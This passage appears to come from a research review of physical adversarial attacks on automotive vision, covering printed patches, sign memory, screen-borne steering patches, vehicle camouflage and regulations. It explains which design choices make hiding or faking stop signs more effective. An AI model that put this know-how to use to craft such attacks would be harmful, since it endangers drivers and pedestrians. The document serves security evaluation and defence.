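None of the sequence-optimised patterns described here was designed for a sign, which is another gap in the testing. Wang and colleagues matched their stop-sign patch to the sizes and distances of a real approach, but they did not reward unbroken runs of misses. *AdROD* makes its claim about stop signs, and that claim has yet to be tested on them against an attack designed to disprove it.

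## Measurements on production vehicles

Apart from the commercial stereo cameras, researchers can run nearly all the systems tested so far on their own computers. The software in a production car is closed. Researchers can show the car a sign and watch what it displays or whether it brakes, but they usually can't read its confidence scores or optimise a pattern directly against its detector.

Most tests on production vehicles concern traffic sign recognition. In an early one, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers designed altered speed limit signs without access to the car's software. The signs consistently fooled the car's recognition system in real driving. The researchers describe this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier, but the test doesn't show how common the weakness is or whether it would lead to dangerous driving.

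### From missed frames to missed stops

In 2023, Wang and colleagues judged hiding attacks by counting traffic violations, whereas earlier researchers had used the share of frames in which the detector missed the object. Wang's team tested three published stop-sign designs on four detectors, in five pairings. No source code was available, so they rebuilt two of the designs and printed images supplied by the creators of the third. Their copy of RP₂ fooled the detector in 61.0% of frames outdoors, close to the 63.5% in the original paper.

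A driving simulator used the measured detection rates, each based on at least 400 frames. The simulated car combined a general tracker with the planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), ten times per setting. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

The five pairings fooled the detectors in about 45% of frames on average but caused no violations. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One design worked in 53.1% of frames overall, but YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car was already tracking the sign when it had to brake.

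The table shows the share of runs with a violation before and after the researchers redesigned the patterns for realistic sizes and the distances at which the car can still stop. It covers only settings in which the car always stopped at a clean sign.

| Design and detector | Speed | Original design | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
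| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rose from zero to about 70%. Matching the sizes alone raised it to 20%, and concentrating on the critical distances alone raised it to 28%. The 10% in the fourth row also required a smoother pattern.

The zero violation rates for the original designs depend partly on how hard the car can brake. In a further test at 35 mph with varied braking and tracker settings, the original FTE design still caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². At a gentler 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. The pattern may not have caused all of these violations, because gentle braking from 35 mph takes about 36 metres, and YOLOv5 found even a clean sign in only 25.3% of frames between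 35 and 40 metres. The paper gives no violation rate for clean signs under gentle braking.

The original designs also worked better on clothing than on signs. In a similar simulation, a published T-shirt pattern led to a collision with the pedestrian in 47% of runs, and a redesigned version in 82%. Against YOLOv5, the published pattern led to collisions in no runs at 25 mph and in 60% at 35 mph. The researchers digitally added the shirt patterns to real video, and the paper gives no collision rate for a plain shirt.

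Wang and colleagues had full knowledge of the detectors and did not test a commercial car, though they named doing so as an important next step. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites their result as a central reason for testing attacks on physical vehicles in closed loop.

### Stickers tested on consumer cars

In 2025, a group led by the same researcher tested traffic sign recognition in production cars from top-selling consumer brands, in what UC Irvine (2025) describes as the first large-scale evaluation of its kind. The team printed three representative attack designs from published research as stickers with swirling, multicoloured patterns. Anyone with a colour printer, a computer with a graphics card and free software could make them. Some stickers hid real signs from the cars, and others made the cars recognise signs that didn't exist.

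Some published attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a commercial system. But they didn't work consistently across systems, and overall success rates were much lower than earlier research had suggested. Success against one production car is therefore weak evidence that a pattern will work on another.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 41–71% that most of the pairings achieved in the 2023 study, which were shares of frames on detectors the attackers knew. On a production car, a pattern has to transfer to an unknown model and then change what the whole system reports. The researchers suggest that the low rates may also be due to spatial memorisation, their name for a design common in commercial sign recognition.

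The tests covered consumer vehicles, and the results may not apply to robotaxis, which often carry lidar and detailed maps that could help them recognise a missing or false sign. UC Irvine mentions Waymo's robotaxis only to show how widespread automated driving has become.

### How spatial memorisation works

A car with spatial memorisation stores a recognised sign and its location until the car has passed that location. This matters even without an attacker. If a lorry blocks the view of a sign for ten seconds in slow traffic, an ordinary tracker with a 60-frame limit loses the sign after two or three seconds, but spatial memory keeps it.

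Spatial memory hinders hiding attacks such as the printed stop-sign patch in *AdROD*. That patch took effect only late in the approach, then hid the sign at close range for long enough to end a track in Apollo. A car with spatial memory could store the sign before the patch takes effect and remember it while it is hidden.

A hiding pattern therefore has to prevent recognition from the moment the sign comes into range. This is difficult for a single print because a pattern that works at one distance often fails at another. In simulation, Wang and colleagues optimised one version of RP₂ for signs that appear small and another for the full range of apparent sizes. The small-size version hid the sign in at least 81% of frames beyond 15 metres, but in only 6.7% between 4 and 5 metres. The full-range version hid it in 98.6% of frames between 4 and 5 metres, but in at most 6.1% between 5 and 20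 metres.

### Why the same memory helps a false sign

To create a false sign, an attacker's pattern needs to fool the car only until the car stores the sign. Ningfei Wang, who led both studies, told UC Irvine that spatial memorisation makes hiding a sign harder but makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

How sign memory affects an attack depends on how many detections the car needs before it stores a sign. Suppose one detection is enough, the car captures n frames during the approach, and detections are independent across frames. If a hiding pattern works in a share h of frames, the car never stores the sign with probability hⁿ. If a false sign fools the detector in a share s of frames, the car stores it with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Over 60 frames, a hiding pattern that works in 90% of frames succeeds in only 0.2% of approaches, while a false sign that works in 10% of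 frames succeeds in 99.8%.

A stricter rule protects against false signs but also makes it harder to store real ones. The table shows the probability that a sign enters memory within 60 independent frames. The same figures apply to a real sign that a pattern partly hides and a false sign that a pattern partly creates.

| Share of frames in which the detector reports the sign | Stored after one detection | Stored after three detections in a row |
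|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 5% |
| 30% | Over 99.9% | 69% |

Real frames are correlated, so detections tend to come in runs. This lowers a car's chance of getting at least one detection and can raise its chance of getting three in a row. But the basic conflict remains, because there is no label showing which signs are real when the software stores or discards them.

The redesigned FTE pattern from the 2023 study shows how a strict rule for storing signs can weaken a car's memory of them. At 35 mph, the pattern made the simulated car run the stop sign every time. Between 25 and 20 metres from the sign, shortly before the car had to brake, YOLOv5 still detected it in 6.6% of frames. At that speed, the car captures about six frames over those five metres. Assuming independent frames, it would store the sign there in about a third of approaches if one detection is enough, but in only about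 0.1% if it needs three in a row, so the memory would give almost no protection.

Memory can also give a brief pattern a lasting effect. Suppose a projector shows a false stop sign for 0.2 seconds, starting when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 50 metres away. If the car stores the sign, it reaches the stored location 3.4 seconds after the projection ends. The false sign stays stored even though all the later frames are clean. This is the reverse of the problem with ADAV, which fails when the earlier frames contain the pattern.

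A car could delete a stored sign if it has a clear view of its location but doesn't detect the sign. But this would again help hiding attacks. The patch in *AdROD* made the detector miss a real sign at the distances where such a check would be most reliable. Lidar could show whether a sign-shaped plate is at the stored location, although it couldn't read the sign.

Spatial memory suits objects that don't move. It can't keep a pedestrian or another car at a fixed location, so it offers little protection against patterned clothing or a screen that hides a moving vehicle. The car could store a false stop sign on a pedestrian's T-shirt at the pedestrian's location when it first recognised the sign. If the pedestrian keeps walking, the software might detect the same sign in several places. This could expose the attack or create several false signs, depending on how the software matches new detections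 to stored ones.

The effect on driving also depends on what the car does with a recognised sign. Some cars only display it to the driver, while others use it to control their speed. UC Irvine lists emergency braking, speeding and ignored signs among the possible consequences. An incorrect icon on the dashboard is a failure of sign recognition, but the driver can still correct for it.

### Moving patterns and the missing tests of defences

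*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested a changing pattern, unlike the fixed stickers in the 2025 study, using a phone screen and a physical test vehicle. The attack, JackZebra, switches between patches that make a learned driving model steer left, steer right or go straight. The vehicle had instructions to go straight throughout, but its steering followed whichever patch was on the screen. It completed the attackers' full sequence in both test environments. During optimisation, the researchers had varied brightness, contrast, size and blur to prepare the patches for real conditions.

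This is stronger evidence of control over time than a count of missed frames, because the vehicle's movement changed what its camera recorded next. But the researchers developed the patches on research driving models, and the test didn't use a production car's software.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a whole-vehicle camouflage pattern on a 1:18 scale model covered with a matt film. The pattern succeeded 72.8% of the time against convolutional networks and 70.6% against vision transformers, two common types of image model. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between simulated and real scenes. A scale model allows tests from many angles but doesn't reproduce the glare, dirt and vibration that affect a full-sized car on the road.

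No published test has run any of the named defences, such as PatchCleanser, ADAV, PercepGuard, PhySense or AdROD, in a production vehicle's own perception system. The closest tests ran PhySense on a Tesla's camera recordings and AdROD on recordings from another organisation's car. AdROD's driving results come from the OpenCDA simulation.

Outside researchers can't easily fill this gap, because they can't insert a defence into closed software. Running a defence on a car's recordings doesn't show how it would interact with the car's own tracker, sign memory and other sensors. A manufacturer could run the defence alongside its normal software and record the alarms without letting them affect the driving. Millions of kilometres of this data would also give a much better estimate of the false alarm rate than the 8.6 hours in the PhySense test.

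### A patterned Toyota and a roadside camera

A public demonstration in August 2026 tested a different kind of commercial detector, Flock Safety's roadside cameras, which read number plates and also identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. Security researcher Bill Swearingen and the media company Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in an adversarial pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con security conference, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

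Swearingen's software tests a pattern on a detector, changes it if the detector still finds the object, and tries again. He reported running about 31 million tests and finding patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. He also said the Def Con test proved the pattern effective. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reported that the camera recorded the car but apparently didn't classify it as one, and noted that this was a single test whose video was not yet public.

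Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gave a later, less favourable account. It reported that the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. Swearingen said that the camera doesn't save a photograph if confidence is below 75%. It still detected the car when only the bodywork was wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

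The demonstration suggests that success against many open detectors doesn't guarantee success against a commercial one, as the 2025 study also found for traffic signs. It also shows that a pattern covering enough of the vehicle can sometimes defeat a detector already in use. But neither account mentions a control with plain wrap over the bodywork and windows. Covering the windows removes a feature that helps identify a car, so the adversarial pattern may not fully explain the result.

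The result is not evidence about driving, because a fixed roadside camera system only has to determine whether to save a photograph of a passing vehicle. An autonomous car approaches the vehicle over many frames, may have lidar or radar, and only has to detect an obstacle, without identifying its make.

### What regulations and standards require

The UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity require manufacturers to test their protections, but the provisions on approval and testing don't prescribe a test against adversarial patterns. *UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2025) covers cars, lorries, buses and other vehicles with at least one electronic control unit. For each vehicle type, a manufacturer must assess the risks from the threats listed in an annex and any other relevant threats, and take proportionate measures against them.

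Two of its provisions concern testing directly. Approval authorities must refuse a vehicle if the manufacturer did not carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures. The authority or its technical service must also test a vehicle of that type to verify that the documented measures are in place. It can test a sample of the measures, focusing on high risks. If a manufacturer identified adversarial patterns as a serious risk and documented a defence, the sample could include that defence. Neither provision sets a required success rate.

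It is unclear whether printed patterns fit the regulation's definition of cybersecurity, which refers to threats to "electrical or electronic components". A sticker can make a component produce the wrong output without interfering with the component itself. GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an amendment that improved the explanations and examples for spoofing threats and took effect in January 2024. Spoofing can mean forged messages or positioning signals as well as false objects, so this amendment alone doesn't establish a duty to test printed patterns.

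Manufacturers must continue to manage risks after a car goes on sale by monitoring for new attacks and assessing whether their measures still work. A newly published pattern that fooled a car already on the road could therefore become relevant to this assessment, even if the pattern didn't exist when the authority approved the car.

A separate specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles. Its published scope covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. A detector's failure to recognise a pedestrian wearing an adversarial pattern could plausibly count as an inadequate output, but the scope doesn't mention such patterns or a test for them.

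According to ISO, the document describes properties that manufacturers can use to argue that a system is free from unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, which *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles in the scope of No. 185. Countries have six months to object before No. 185 counts as adopted, according to a United Nations notice (2026), so the period runs into early 2027.

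According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation gives manufacturers four main duties. They must have a safety management system; test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads; document a safety case; and monitor vehicles after they go into service. The safety case must show that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers normal, critical and failure situations and how to establish that a simulation is credible, but it creates no new obligations.

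These summaries list types of testing but don't mention a required test against adversarial patterns. A manufacturer could include a patterned stop sign or a screen on a moving van in any of the three test environments. But the rules are for automated driving systems, so they wouldn't by themselves require such a test for a conventional car with only traffic-sign recognition, the function that the 2025 study found vulnerable.
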